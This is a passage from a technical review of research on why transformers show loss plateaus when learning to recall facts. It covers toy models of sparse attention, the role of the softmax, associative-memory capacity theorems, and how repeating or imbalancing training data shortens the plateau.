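That puts the end of the plateau at about $1.25\sqrt d\, T$, or 5,100 units in the example, which is much closer to the simulations.

### From the toy model to transformers

The same researchers then trained real transformers on versions of the task. The main one had two layers of four heads and was trained with Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers. The relevant token now appeared at a random position, marked by an extra input feature, so the model had to find it by its content. The loss again stayed flat and then dropped sharply.

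They also trained a four-layer transformer to recall information from its context. Each prompt lists pairs of tokens and then repeats the first token of one pair, and the model has to predict the second. This task requires an induction head, and therefore sparse attention in two layers. The number of pairs corresponds to $T$, and the number of distinct tokens to $d$. The table gives the exponents of the fitted power laws.

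| Model | Exponent of length | Exponent of dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toy model | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| One layer, one head, Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| One layer, one head, plain gradient descent | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| In-context recall, four layers, Adam | 2.25 | 0.79 |

Longer sequences and higher dimensions prolong the plateau in every case, as the theory predicts, but the exponents vary widely. The toy model underestimates the effect of dimension in particular. Under that model, doubling $d$ should lengthen the plateau by about 40 percent, but in the two-layer transformer the increase is about 145 percent.

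The optimizer made the largest difference. On the hardest versions of the task, Adam ended the plateau almost 100 times sooner than plain gradient descent. It also reduced the effect of sequence length. Doubling the length made the plateau about 1.5 times as long with Adam, compared with 2.1 times without it. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, so its predictions for models trained with Adam can only be rough. Model size mattered little. Doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12 percent and doubling the number of layers by about 4 percent, though the researchers did not retune the learning rate for each size.

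The exponent of 2.25 for in-context recall is surprisingly high. Doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau almost five times as long. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues suspect the exponent is so high because two attention patterns have to form together, and each adds to it. Consistent with this, both patterns appeared at the same time, and the loss dropped sharply only once.

The theory applies to biographies only by analogy. Like an input to the toy model, a biography contains one relevant item among many tokens. But the toy model applies the same matrix to every input, whereas a model of biographies has to learn separate facts for each person. If the number of people plays the role of $d$, the near-linear growth of the biography plateau corresponds to an exponent close to 1, between the toy model's 0.5 and the two-layer transformer's 1.3. The theory can explain why the plateau lengthens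 with the number of people, but it does not predict the near-linear rate.

### Which comes first, the weights or the attention?

In the toy model, the weights change before attention does. Zucchet and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite from the biographies, where the attention-based recall circuit emerges before the feed-forward layers form their associative memories.

The two findings are compatible, because one concerns what starts to change first and the other what is largely finished first. The toy model produces both orders in a single run. With $d = 64$ and $T = 512$, attention to the relevant token reaches 50 percent when $\Delta a$ is about 6.2. At that point $w$ is roughly 3.6, less than half its final value of 8. With $d = 1{,}024$, the final value would be 32, and $w$ would be only about 11 percent of the way there. So the weights need a small head start, but when there is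 a lot to learn about the relevant token, attention is in place long before the weights reach their final values. A model that has to store 384,000 facts is presumably an extreme case of this.

The word "weights" also refers to different things in the two studies. The matrix $W$ covers everything that happens to a token after attention selects it. In the biography model, the first useful signal at a name could come from the embeddings or the value matrices while the feed-forward layers still store almost nothing. The attention measurements on the biographies leave out the values, so they can't show whether such a signal appears first. Recording $g \cdot (v_t - o)$ at the names during the first few thousand steps would test this directly.

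The toy model uses squared error and language models train on cross-entropy, but the order of learning is the same in both. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, analyzed a one-layer model that predicts the next token from a context in which some tokens identify the answer and others are uninformative. The attention scores start at zero and grow at a rate proportional to the strength of the output weights, so they stay at zero until those weights grow. Until attention saturates, the output weights grow like $\log t$ and the scores like $(\log t)^2$, so the scores eventually grow faster.

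Vashisht and Ramaswamy also show that a model doesn't always need focused attention to reach a low loss. When they made queries and keys learn 100 times more slowly than values and outputs, the loss still went to zero with nearly uniform attention. When queries and keys learned 100 times faster instead, nearly all the attention went to the informative tokens. In a six-layer model on a question-answering dataset, raising the learning rate of queries and keys by a factor of 20 increased the share of examples with most attention on the relevant words from 13 to 43 percent, but the task score only rose from 56.1 to 56.9. Attention is therefore a bottleneck only when the values can't compensate for diffuse attention. In the biographies they apparently can't, or at least not quickly, since better attention patterns sped up learning so much.

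Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar pattern later in training, when attention often settles early and the values continue to improve. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) derives this from the two gradients. The scores stop changing once all the values a head attends to are equally useful, but the values keep changing as long as any error remains. In the toy model, by contrast, $w$ stays at the best value for the current attention after the sharp drop, and the remaining progress comes from attention slowly approaching 100 percent. This is probably because the weights have little left to learn when there is only a single matrix, but much more when there are facts about thousands of people.

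Asking which comes first may be less useful when a task has several parts. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* studies sequences in which the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. The paper compares a transformer that can attend to all the relevant positions with others that can attend only to the most recent 4, 8 or 12 tokens. During training, the full model's predictions came close to those of each restricted model in turn. At each stage it therefore learned which positions to attend to and what to do with their information together, rather than learning all the attention patterns first and then all the transformations.

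### Does the softmax cause the plateau?

A rival explanation is that the softmax gives queries and keys too little gradient. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) proves that their expected gradients vanish in the extreme case where attention is uniform and the vectors at all positions have become the same. The formula for the scores' gradient gives the same result, since every value then equals the average.

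*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) extends the analysis to random initial weights and very long sequences. Below a critical scale of the query and key weights, attention is nearly uniform and the gradients of those weights vanish. Above that scale, attention concentrates on a few random tokens and training becomes unstable. In experiments on children's stories, a one-layer model with small initial weights gradually learned to focus its attention, while a model with large initial weights did not recover from its bad start. Learning is therefore slow when attention starts out nearly uniform, but this is a better starting point than sharp attention to the wrong tokens.

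Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, argue most directly that the softmax slows learning. They trained vision transformers on a grid of four images, two of digits and two of clothing. If the digits match, the model has to classify the clothing at the top right, and otherwise the clothing at the bottom left. The models first learned to recognize clothing and picked one of the two items at random, for an accuracy of 40 to 55 percent. They then made no progress, often for hundreds of epochs, before suddenly learning to compare the digits. During the plateau, query and key weights in the first layer received gradients about 3 to 10 times smaller than value weights did.

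At this stage, attention favoured the clothing and was weak and even across the digits, which Hoffmann and colleagues call local uniform attention. The biography model shows a similar pattern early in training, when its attention shifts from the name to the relation words.

The researchers then changed the temperature $\tau$, the number the softmax divides the scores by. A lower temperature makes attention more concentrated. They also tried rescaling the gradients and, separately, NormSoftmax, which divides the scores by their actual spread whenever that spread is smaller than the usual temperature.

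| Change | Runs that learned the full task | Average epoch of the sudden improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None ($\tau = 8$) | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 |
| Lower temperature ($\tau = 1/3$) | 10 of 10 | 67 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 |

NormSoftmax also made the sudden improvement of a language model trained on Wikipedia happen earlier. The gradients in the original models were small but not zero, and all of these models learned the task when trained for 3,000 epochs.

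These results show that the softmax can prolong a plateau considerably, but they are weaker evidence that it causes one. At temperature $\tau$, the gradient reaching the query-key product is $\frac{1}{\tau}\alpha_t\, g \cdot (v_t - o)$. Lowering $\tau$ from 8 to 1/3 multiplies $\frac{1}{\tau}$ by 24, and it also makes the attention weights respond 24 times as strongly to any change in that product. This would speed up attention learning whether the original obstacle was the softmax or values that are not yet useful.

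Rescaling the gradients tests the softmax explanation more directly. It worked on the main task, but none of the four runs succeeded on a harder version in which digits and clothing could swap places within each row, whereas NormSoftmax succeeded in three of four. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, rescaling failed because most of the gradient came from the clothing, so amplifying it mainly improved the recognition of clothing. A larger gradient helps little if it carries the wrong information, which is also the problem Zucchet and colleagues describe in the biographies.

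Plateaus also occur in models that have no attention softmax whose gradient could vanish. These include the recurrent model trained on biographies and models with linear attention, which Gopalani and Hu used specifically to exclude this explanation. The softmax does seem to affect how abruptly a plateau ends. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares linear and softmax attention on a copying task with growing amounts of training data. With linear attention, the copying pattern sharpened gradually as the training set grew beyond about 100 examples. With softmax attention, it appeared in a single jump at about 300. That experiment varies the amount of data rather than the training time, but the toy model behaves similarly over time, because the exponential in its softmax turns steady growth into an abrupt rise.

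Small gradients alone probably don't explain the length of the plateau on the biographies. The models were trained with a variant of Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A small gradient that kept pointing the same way would therefore still move the queries and keys at close to normal speed. Adam cannot correct for a gradient that changes direction with the people in each batch, so the queries and keys would move more slowly in that case.

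## What has been proved about learning to recall facts

The gradient formulas explain how attention and values slow each other's learning, but the toy model built on them learns a single matrix and stores nothing about individuals. Since late 2024, several papers have proved theorems about transformers that have separate facts to learn. All of them study heavily simplified setups, with one layer, invented tokens, and usually some part of the network left untrained.

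### Facts as a sum of outer products

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, begin with the simplest associative memory, a single matrix $W$. Every input $x$ has a vector $e_x$ and every output $y$ a vector $u_y$, all of length 1 and pointing in random directions. To store an output $f(x)$ for each of $N$ inputs, one adds up an outer product for every pair (the matrix of all products between the entries of the two vectors):

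$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top, \qquad W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{z \neq x} (e_z \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(z)}$$

Multiplying $W$ by $e_x$ returns the right output plus interference from every other stored pair. The memory works as long as the right output still scores highest.

Orthogonal input vectors would not interfere with each other, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ of them. Random vectors are nearly orthogonal, and most of their interference cancels. The right output scores higher than any given wrong one by 1 on average, with a variance of about $2/d + 2N/d^2$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the standard deviation is 0.15, so the average margin is almost seven standard deviations and errors are very rare, even though the matrix stores ten times as many pairs as there are dimensions.

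Nichani and colleagues prove that if no two inputs share an output, the capacity grows like $d^2$, the number of entries in $W$, up to logarithmic factors. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a sharp limit for the same kind of memory, $N \ln N = d^2/2$, or about 46,500 pairs for $d = 1{,}000$. Reaching this limit takes a different storage mechanism from the earlier construction. A feed-forward layer with $m$ hidden units can store roughly $md$ pairs, so widening the layer can compensate for short vectors.

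A single gradient step on a simple loss produces the sum of outer products that stores the pairs. Gradient descent therefore learns the pairs easily, without a plateau, when the input vector isn't mixed with others and the error reaches the same place as the input. Learning is harder in a language model because the subject is one token among many.

### Finding the fact among noise

In the recall task of Nichani and colleagues, each prompt has one subject token and one relation token at random positions among noise tokens, and ends with a marker where the model must give the answer. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts. Each relation has at most $D$ possible answers, and no two relations share an answer, just as no capital city is also a president.

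They prove that one attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer can answer every prompt correctly if either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights number about $SR$, again up to logarithmic factors. Queries and keys filter out the noise in both cases. When attention also stores the facts, the subject token raises the scores of all its answers under any relation, the relation token raises the scores of all answers of its type, and only the correct answer gets both increases. Chughtai and colleagues found this additive mechanism in Pythia, and the proof shows that it can store facts almost as efficiently as possible. The proof also makes it less surprising that the transformer of Palit and colleagues recalled facts without any feed-forward layers. When the feed-forward layer stores the facts, attention just adds the vectors for subject and relation, and the feed-forward layer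 looks up the sum. With only one layer of each kind, this lookup has to come after attention, whereas the standard account places it at the subject's position.

Training may not find the suitable weights that a proof shows to exist, so Nichani and colleagues trained many one-layer models on prompts of 32 tokens and searched for the largest set of facts that each could recall with 99 percent accuracy. The size of this set grew in proportion to the total number of parameters, and models could trade feed-forward weights for attention weights.

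They also prove a lower bound. To reach zero loss on random facts, a model with vocabulary size $|\mathcal V|$ needs at least

$$SR \log_2 D + (1-c)\, RD \log_2 \frac{|\mathcal V|}{D}$$

bits, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the cost of recording which answer each subject has, and the second the cost of recording which answers each relation has at all. A model at the no-knowledge baseline has paid only the second. For the invented biographies, the first term comes to about 59 bits per person, or 3.8 million bits for 64,000 people. That is less than a tenth of a bit for each of the 44 million parameters in the model of Zucchet and colleagues, so lack of space is an unlikely reason for the plateau.

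The lower bound counts bits, so fewer parameters can hold the same number of bits if each is more precise. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) finds that the number of facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its dimension, and cites a proof that about $\sqrt N$ parameters are enough for $N$ facts. These results seem to contradict the linear rule, but Nichani and colleagues note that the constructions with $\sqrt N$ parameters need about $\sqrt N$ bits per parameter, which rules them out at ordinary precision.

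### Why the relation comes first

To prove something about the course of training, Nichani and colleagues simplify the model further. It has one head with linear attention, no feed-forward layer, and a separate orthogonal vector for every token. Each token $z$ then has its own attention weight $k(z)$ and its own set of numbers $v(a,z)$, which specify how strongly it promotes each answer $a$. The logit of an answer is the sum of $k(z)\,v(a,z)$ over the tokens in the prompt. For a subject or relation token, gradient descent with infinitely small steps gives

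$$\dot v(a,z) = p(z)\,k(z)\,\bigl[p^*(a|z) - \hat p(a|z)\bigr], \qquad \dot k(z) = p(z)\sum_a v(a,z)\,\bigl[p^*(a|z) - \hat p(a|z)\bigr]$$

Here $p(z)$ is the share of prompts that contain $z$. The bracket is the difference between how often $a$ is the answer in those prompts and the average probability the model gives $a$.

As in the toy model of sparse attention, each factor's growth depends on the other, but the equations now contain the frequency $p(z)$. A given relation occurs in one prompt out of $R$ and a given subject in one out of $S$, so when there are many more subjects than relations, the relation weights grow much faster. All weights start close to zero and grow exponentially, so even a moderate difference in growth rates produces an enormous difference in size. Nichani and colleagues prove that at some point in training, the model's predictions come arbitrarily close to the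 distribution of answers for the relation while all subject weights are still negligible. They call this the hallucination stage because a model asked for the capital of France would give a random capital. They also prove that the loss eventually goes to zero.

They trained such a model with $S = 16$, $R = 4$ and $D = 8$. There are 32 answers, so the loss starts at $\ln 32 \approx 3.47$. It then stalls at $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, the no-knowledge baseline for eight equally common answers, and later falls to zero. The biography models go through the same three phases.

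The theorem does not cover this run. It requires $S \ge 8R\sqrt{2D}$, which is 128 subjects here, and a large supply of different noise tokens. The proof also relies on initial weights far smaller than anyone would use in practice, whereas the run started at $10^{-5}$. These requirements come from cautious bounds. The proof caps the growth rate of the subject weights at $2/S$, then requires $S$ to be large enough that they remain tiny for as long as the relations could need.

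The actual growth rates explain why 16 subjects are enough. Near the start, a token's weights grow at the rate $p(z)$ times the length of the vector of differences in the bracket. If all answers are equally common, this gives

| | Share of prompts | Length of the difference | Growth rate | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each relation | 1/4 | 0.31 | 0.077 | about 150 |
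| Each subject | 1/16 | 0.47 | 0.029 | about 390 |

By the time the relation weights have grown 100,000-fold, the subject weights have grown only about 80-fold and are still below 0.001. Learning the relations doesn't speed up learning the subjects. Averaged over the four relations, the model's predictions for a subject are still uniform over all 32 answers, as they were at the start. On this rough estimate, the plateau starts at about 150 units of time and ends at about 390.

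The same calculation implies that the plateau lengthens almost in proportion to the number of subjects, $S$, because a subject's growth rate is proportional to $1/S$ and a relation's doesn't depend on $S$. Zucchet and colleagues measured this near-linear growth in the biographies, and the sparse-attention model could not predict it. The account also agrees with the word-frequency explanation in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*.

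In the equations, however, each subject has its own attention weight. Learning to attend to one subject doesn't help the model attend to another, so each weight has to grow from near zero separately. The interventions on attention suggested instead that all the people share an obstacle. The theorem doesn't refute that, but it shows that a plateau at the relation-only baseline can arise without a shared obstacle, even if the plateau lengthens as the number of people grows.

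Linear attention also lets the relation gain attention without taking any from the subject, so it leaves out the competition behind the early fall in attention to names. Nichani and colleagues saw the relation-only stage when they trained one softmax head with random embeddings too, but they have no proof for that case.

### Limited data and overlapping embeddings

On a finite dataset, a gradient that points in the right direction on average can still be mostly noise. This problem doesn't arise in an analysis that assumes infinitely small steps and unlimited prompts. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) calculate how much data the attention layer needs. They drop relations from the task. A prompt consists of $L$ random tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, one of which determines the answer, and every token has a different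 answer. The embeddings are random vectors of dimension $d < V$, so they overlap. An extra "trigger" vector marks the token that determines the answer, as if an earlier layer had already flagged it.

Training consists of three gradient steps on $N$ examples, starting from zero weights:

1. A small step on the value matrix. Attention is uniform, so the matrix associates each answer with the average of all tokens in the prompt.
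2. A large step on the queries and keys, which use those weak associations to start favouring the trigger.
3. A large step on the value matrix again, now with focused attention.

Values and attention take turns in the same order as in the sparse-attention model. Nearly everything depends on the second step. Once attention can pick out the marked token, learning the answers is a simple linear problem. Vural and colleagues prove that the model recalls almost everything if the signal in that step exceeds the sum of three disturbances, up to logarithmic factors:

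$$\frac{1}{VL^2} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{1}{N\sqrt{L}\,d\,\min(d,L)} + \frac{1}{N\sqrt{Vd}\,\min(d,L)} + \frac{1}{N d\sqrt{m}}$$

| Term | Source |
| --- | --- |
| $1/(VL^2)$, the signal | Each token determines the answer in only one of $V$ examples, and uniform attention dilutes it by $1/L$ in the first step and again in the second |
| $1/(N\sqrt L\, d \min(d,L))$, gradient noise | In a finite dataset, some tokens happen to occur often with the wrong answers |
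| $1/(N\sqrt{Vd}\min(d,L))$, mean bias | The average token vector is not zero, so all prompts have a component in common |
| $1/(Nd\sqrt m)$, feed-forward noise | The first feed-forward matrix is random and never trains, and its $m$ units average out only part of the randomness |

All three disturbances shrink with more data and longer vectors. Without a feed-forward layer, the last term disappears and mean bias sets the limit. The condition becomes $N \gtrsim \sqrt V L^2 / d^{3/2}$ when $L$ is larger than $d$. Doubling the prompt length then requires four times as many examples, or vectors about 2.5 times as long. When feed-forward noise dominates instead, doubling the prompt length requires four times as many examples or 16 times the width.

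For short prompts, a model can therefore be about as small as its capacity allows and learn from little more data than it takes to see every token once. For long prompts, it needs either extra parameters or extra data. When Vural and colleagues let $L$ grow with $V$ and used about $V \log V$ examples, the number of parameters an attention-only model needed grew like $V^{2.02}$. With $V^{1.5}$ examples, the exponent dropped to 1.42, close to the predicted 1.32.

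The theorem covers only three training steps, too few to have a plateau whose length could be measured. It concerns whether attention starts out in the right direction. When the researchers instead trained with Adam for 16 passes over the data, more data and shorter prompts still helped, but the exponents changed during training, and the model eventually came close to its full capacity even with long prompts. The condition therefore describes early training rather than a permanent limit. The researchers also prove that any method using only noisy versions of the information in the initial gradients fails if $N$ is below about $V \min(1, L/d^2)$. This requirement is weaker than the one for the three-step procedure, so part of the stricter requirement may be specific to that procedure.

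The trigger makes this model more like the biography findings than the separate attention weights of Nichani and colleagues do. It is the same vector for every relevant token, so examples about one token improve attention to all the others. But the trigger also provides a shared feature for heads to attend to, whereas a transformer trained on biographies has to learn one that names have in common.

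### A saddle point in using stored facts

The relation-only stage is close to a saddle point. If a subject's weights were exactly zero, both equations would give a gradient of zero and the model would never learn about that subject. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model reaches a saddle point and escapes it in a different task, where the model already stores the facts and has to learn to use them. A prompt might read "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model first has to identify the hidden relation, nationality, and then apply it to Curie.

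The clearest case has three subjects, three answers, and six relations, one for each way of pairing them. At first the model guesses among the six, with a loss of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$. It soon learns to ignore Curie's name, which gives no information about the relation, and to divide its attention equally among the four tokens of the two examples. This rules out four relations, leaving the correct one and the one that swaps the two answers. The loss then stays near $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ because the feed-forward layer receives only the sum of the four vectors, which doesn't record which answer came with which subject.

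Let $v_1, \dots, v_4$ be the attention weights on the first subject, its answer, the second subject and its answer. The correct relation leads the swapped one by

$$2(v_1 - v_3)(v_2 - v_4)$$

With equal weights, both factors are zero, so changing either one alone leaves the lead at zero. The model has to put more weight on both the subject and the answer of the same pair. Huang and colleagues add a small random perturbation at this point and prove that, with high probability, gradient descent then leaves the saddle and moves towards weights that are equal within each pair but differ between pairs. With weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, the lead is 0.18. The model divides its logits by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.05, a value from their experiments, this lead makes the correct relation about 37 times as probable as the swapped one.

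For larger sets of facts, they prove that the number of training prompts needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In their experiments, eight prompts were often enough. A model that has already stored the facts can therefore learn where to attend from very little data. This is consistent with the idea that attention learned on some people also works for others.

The assumptions are strong, however. The researchers build the feed-forward memory by hand and freeze it, use orthogonal embeddings, and train only 13 attention scores, which depend on position, not on the tokens. They also supply the correct relation as an intermediate target. Without that target, this model can't do better than one in three in the three-subject case. A similar attention pattern appeared when they pretrained the memory and then trained the whole attention layer. None of this involves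 storing new facts, so although the theorem gives an exact example of a saddle caused by attention, it doesn't show that the biography plateau is one.

### Facts in the embeddings

All these theorems treat the token vectors as fixed. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) allows them to be trained, so the facts can be stored in the vectors themselves. In the paper's construction, the embedding of a subject is a row of blocks, one for each relation, and each block contains a code for the answer. The feed-forward layer selects the block that matches the relation and stores nothing about individual subjects. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, an embedding dimension and layer width of order $R \log N$ are enough. The total number of parameters is about the same as in the earlier theorems, because there are $N$ embeddings to store.

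Training finds solutions of this kind. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, one-layer models with trainable embeddings recalled all 65,536 facts at a dimension of 128, while models with frozen random embeddings needed 512. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze a trained model, generated new random facts, and computed subject embeddings that encode them. The unchanged feed-forward layer produced correct answers to many questions about the new facts, so it must have learned to select answers rather than store them.

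This resembles the standard account of recall more closely than the fixed-embedding constructions do, since the subject's vector already contains all its attributes before the relation selects one. But most names span several tokens, so a real model has to build such a vector in its early layers. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues could read answers from the subject's last token with a linear map for each relation, and this worked best 50 to 80 percent of the way through the network. That evidence is correlational, unlike the test with the frozen layer.

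Their theorems establish which solutions exist, not how training reaches them, and the task rules out a relation-only stage. All relations share the same 4,096 answers and use each exactly once, so knowing the relation doesn't narrow down the answer. When the embeddings were too small for all the facts, 78 to 84 percent of the errors were correct answers for the same subject under a different relation. A model on the biography plateau makes the opposite mistake, giving an answer of the right type that belongs to someone else. The kind of error can therefore help distinguish a model whose embeddings are too small from one that has not yet learned to use the name.

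## Changing the data to shorten the plateau

If the plateau comes from an obstacle common to everyone in the data, a model could get past it by forming its attention patterns on a few people who appear often, then using the same patterns for everyone else. Repeating those few people's biographies should end the plateau sooner, even though the others appear less often. But in the theoretical model of Nichani and colleagues, every subject has its own attention weight, so extra biographies of one person don't help with recall for anyone else. Changing the data therefore tests the circuit account without intervening inside the model.

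### Some people more often than others

Zucchet and colleagues ranked their invented people and sampled the $i$-th with a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. An exponent of 0 gives the uniform sampling of their main experiment. An exponent of 1 gives Zipf's law, which roughly describes how often words occur in natural text. For 64,000 people and 16,000 steps of 128 biographies, the formula implies these averages:

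| Exponent | Share of biographies about the 1,000 most common people | Biographies of the most common person | Biographies of the rarest person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.6% | 32 | 32 |
| 0.6 | 18% | 9,900 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 37% | 49,600 | 7 |
| 1 | 64% | 176,000 | 3 |

The researchers tried exponents in steps of 0.2 on populations of 4,000 to 256,000. The plateau was shortest with exponents between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. Higher exponents made it longer again, probably because the model overfitted to the few people who dominated the data. Under Zipf's law, the most common person has about 11 biographies in every batch.

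Zucchet and colleagues also tried a simpler imbalance, in which a group of "celebrities" appeared 2 to 16 times as often as anyone else. With 4,000 celebrities among 64,000 people and a weight of 8, celebrities account for 35 percent of the biographies, and everyone else appears about 30 percent less often than before. This imbalance helped about as much as the power law. Allen-Zhu and Li had already found that celebrities help in a similar setup. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the effect was larger there because everyone else had only one biography, whereas their own training data never repeats a biography.

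Imbalance shortens the plateau but slows the learning that follows. Every person counts equally in the average loss, so in the long run the average depends on the rarest people, whom the model learns last. With an exponent of 0.8, the rarest person appears 7 times instead of 32. As expected, the exponent with the lowest final loss was higher when the population was larger or training was shorter, since the plateau then takes up more of the run.

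Part of the shortening may occur because a model could leave the plateau without having learned anything useful about the 60,000 people who aren't celebrities. The evaluation covered everyone equally, and learning only the 4,000 celebrities would already lower the average loss from 6.8 to about 6.4. The results at the end of training are better evidence that unequal sampling helps. With large populations, models trained this way had learned more about the population as a whole.

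### Warming up on a subset

Changing the sampling during training can avoid much of the trade-off. In the warm-up experiments, Zucchet and colleagues first trained on a subset of the people and then on everyone, sampling uniformly in both stages. In one of the settings they tried, a warm-up of 1,500 steps on 8,000 people, the model sees 24 biographies of each person. With uniform sampling from 64,000 people, it would have seen 3 of each in the same number of steps. Warm-ups increased the model's final knowledge more than the best power law did, especially for large populations.

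For 128,000 people, long warm-ups on many people worked best. The model might simply have been learning fewer people well, so the researchers trained another model on only 83,000. It got 97.7 percent of their attributes right, or 63.3 percent for the whole population, compared with 94.9 percent for the model with a warm-up.

This result is hard to explain if every person has a separate threshold. The largest warm-up group had 32,000 people, so even if the model was perfect on that group, it must have been at least 93 percent accurate on the other 96,000. The warm-up took at least 1,000 of the 16,000 steps, so those other people appeared at most 15 times on average. Under uniform sampling they would have appeared 16 times, yet the model would have ended up knowing less. Something it learned from the warm-up group evidently helped it learn about the others.

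Repetition may also do less harm at the start of training than at the end. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied how early the learning rate began to fall. The earlier it fell, the fewer times data could be repeated before validation loss rose, and a constant rate allowed the most repetition. This is possibly because a model fits repeated samples more closely when its steps are small. The biography models start at their highest learning rate, so a warm-up would repeat data when it is likely to do the least harm. However, the study tested high-quality text in general rather than facts specifically.

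### The theory of repetition

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues added repetition to their toy model, which must find the one relevant vector among $T$ vectors of dimension $d$ and learn how to transform it. They distinguished repetition within a prompt from repetition across examples.

Within a prompt, the relevant vector appears $B$ times instead of once. Uniform attention then gives it a total weight of $B/T$, and the plateau lasts for a time proportional to

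$$\frac{\sqrt d\, T}{B}$$

Doubling $B$ therefore halves the plateau. In a two-layer transformer trained on a similar task, doubling $B$ shortened the plateau by about 43 percent. The biographies already contain this kind of repetition, because the person's name appears in all six sentences.

Repetition across examples works less directly. With probability $p$, one fixed vector takes the place of the relevant one, much as a celebrity's name might. The model then learns to transform this vector faster than any other. Let $\tilde w$ measure its progress on the repeated vector, $w$ its progress in all other directions, and $\Delta a$ the lead of the relevant attention score. Near the start of training,

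$$\dot{\tilde w} = \frac{p}{T}(1+\Delta a), \qquad \dot w = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt d\,T}(1+\Delta a), \qquad \dot{\Delta a} = \frac{p}{T}\,\tilde w + \frac{1-p}{\sqrt d\,T}\,w$$

In the last equation, the first term is the early signal that the repeated vector gives to attention. The plateau now lasts for a time proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}$$

Without repetition, the formula reduces to the earlier result, $\sqrt d\,T$. As $p$ approaches 1, $d$ drops out, leaving only $T$. For $p = 0.2$, the formula gives a plateau 44 percent shorter when $d = 64$ and 84 percent shorter when $d = 1{,}024$, so repetition shortens the plateau most when there is a lot to learn. Simulations of the toy model matched the formula closely. The two-layer transformer showed the same trends, but no power law fitted its results. As in the biographies, the advantage is temporary because the other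 directions have fewer examples to learn from.

The researchers then tested both kinds of repetition on in-context recall, where a four-layer transformer has to find a token's partner in a list of pairs. When the queried token appeared several times in the list, the model learned the task up to 4 times as fast. When two particular tokens served as the query more often than the rest, it learned up to twice as fast. Both figures come from test data without repetition. More repetition always sped up learning on the training data, but too much led to overfitting, because the partner of a token that occurs several times is also the most frequent value in the list, and the model can learn to pick that value instead of looking up the queried token.

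Those factors of 4 and 2 apply to copying from the prompt, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers for facts stored in the weights. The general effect was reported before either study and is not limited to recall. In 2024, Charton and Kempe showed that transformers learn some arithmetic tasks much faster when a subset of the examples recurs more often than the rest. The learning curves for these tasks also had many plateaus, which repetition shortened.

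### Does the recall circuit form earlier?

Faster learning doesn't prove that the recall circuit formed earlier. In simulations of the toy model, attention rises sooner with repetition. For the power-law, celebrity and warm-up experiments, Zucchet and colleagues report loss and accuracy but no attention patterns, and they ran each setting with a single random seed.

Their closest evidence is that the model trained on eight groups of people in turn formed attention patterns early. During its first 2,000 steps, that model saw only 8,000 people, each about 32 times. But the researchers compared its patterns with those of a model trained on everyone, using checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, which is too far apart to date the change precisely. A more direct test would take patterns at the same step from a model with a warm-up and one without, then use them to train new models on people neither had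 seen.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, offer support from a different task. They trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, sampled by Zipf's law. No rule predicts the bits, so the model has to store every sequence in its weights. In 12-layer models, the number of presentations needed to learn a sequence fell roughly as $k^{-0.7}$ with its rank $k$. A sequence 100 times rarer than another therefore needed only about 1/25 as many presentations, and the model learned it about 4 times later. Since the models learned the rarer sequences later, they must have become better at memorizing during training. When the researchers replaced all the sequences after 40,000 steps, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time.

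To find out what carried over, Nguyen and colleagues copied one-layer models at intervals during training, froze their attention, and trained only the feed-forward layers on new sequences. Copies whose attention output distinguished the sequences more clearly did better. This is consistent with attention learning a reusable mechanism while the feed-forward layers store individual sequences. But the copies also kept their partly trained feed-forward layers, so attention may not fully explain the results. Each sequence also always appears in the same form, so the models are memorizing sequences rather than acquiring knowledge in the sense used for the biographies.

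Learning earlier facts can also help a model retrieve later ones without making them easier to store. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught two models the same new capitals of fictional countries, always as statements like "The capital of X is Y". One model had previously seen other capitals in five formats, including questions and dialogue, and the other had seen them only as statements. Both completed the new statements almost perfectly, with no detectable difference in how well they had learned the facts in that wording. But given "- Capital of X:", a format new to both, the first model was right 97.7 percent of the time and the second was never right. Even when the earlier capitals had been wrong, practice with another format raised accuracy on this one to 64 percent.

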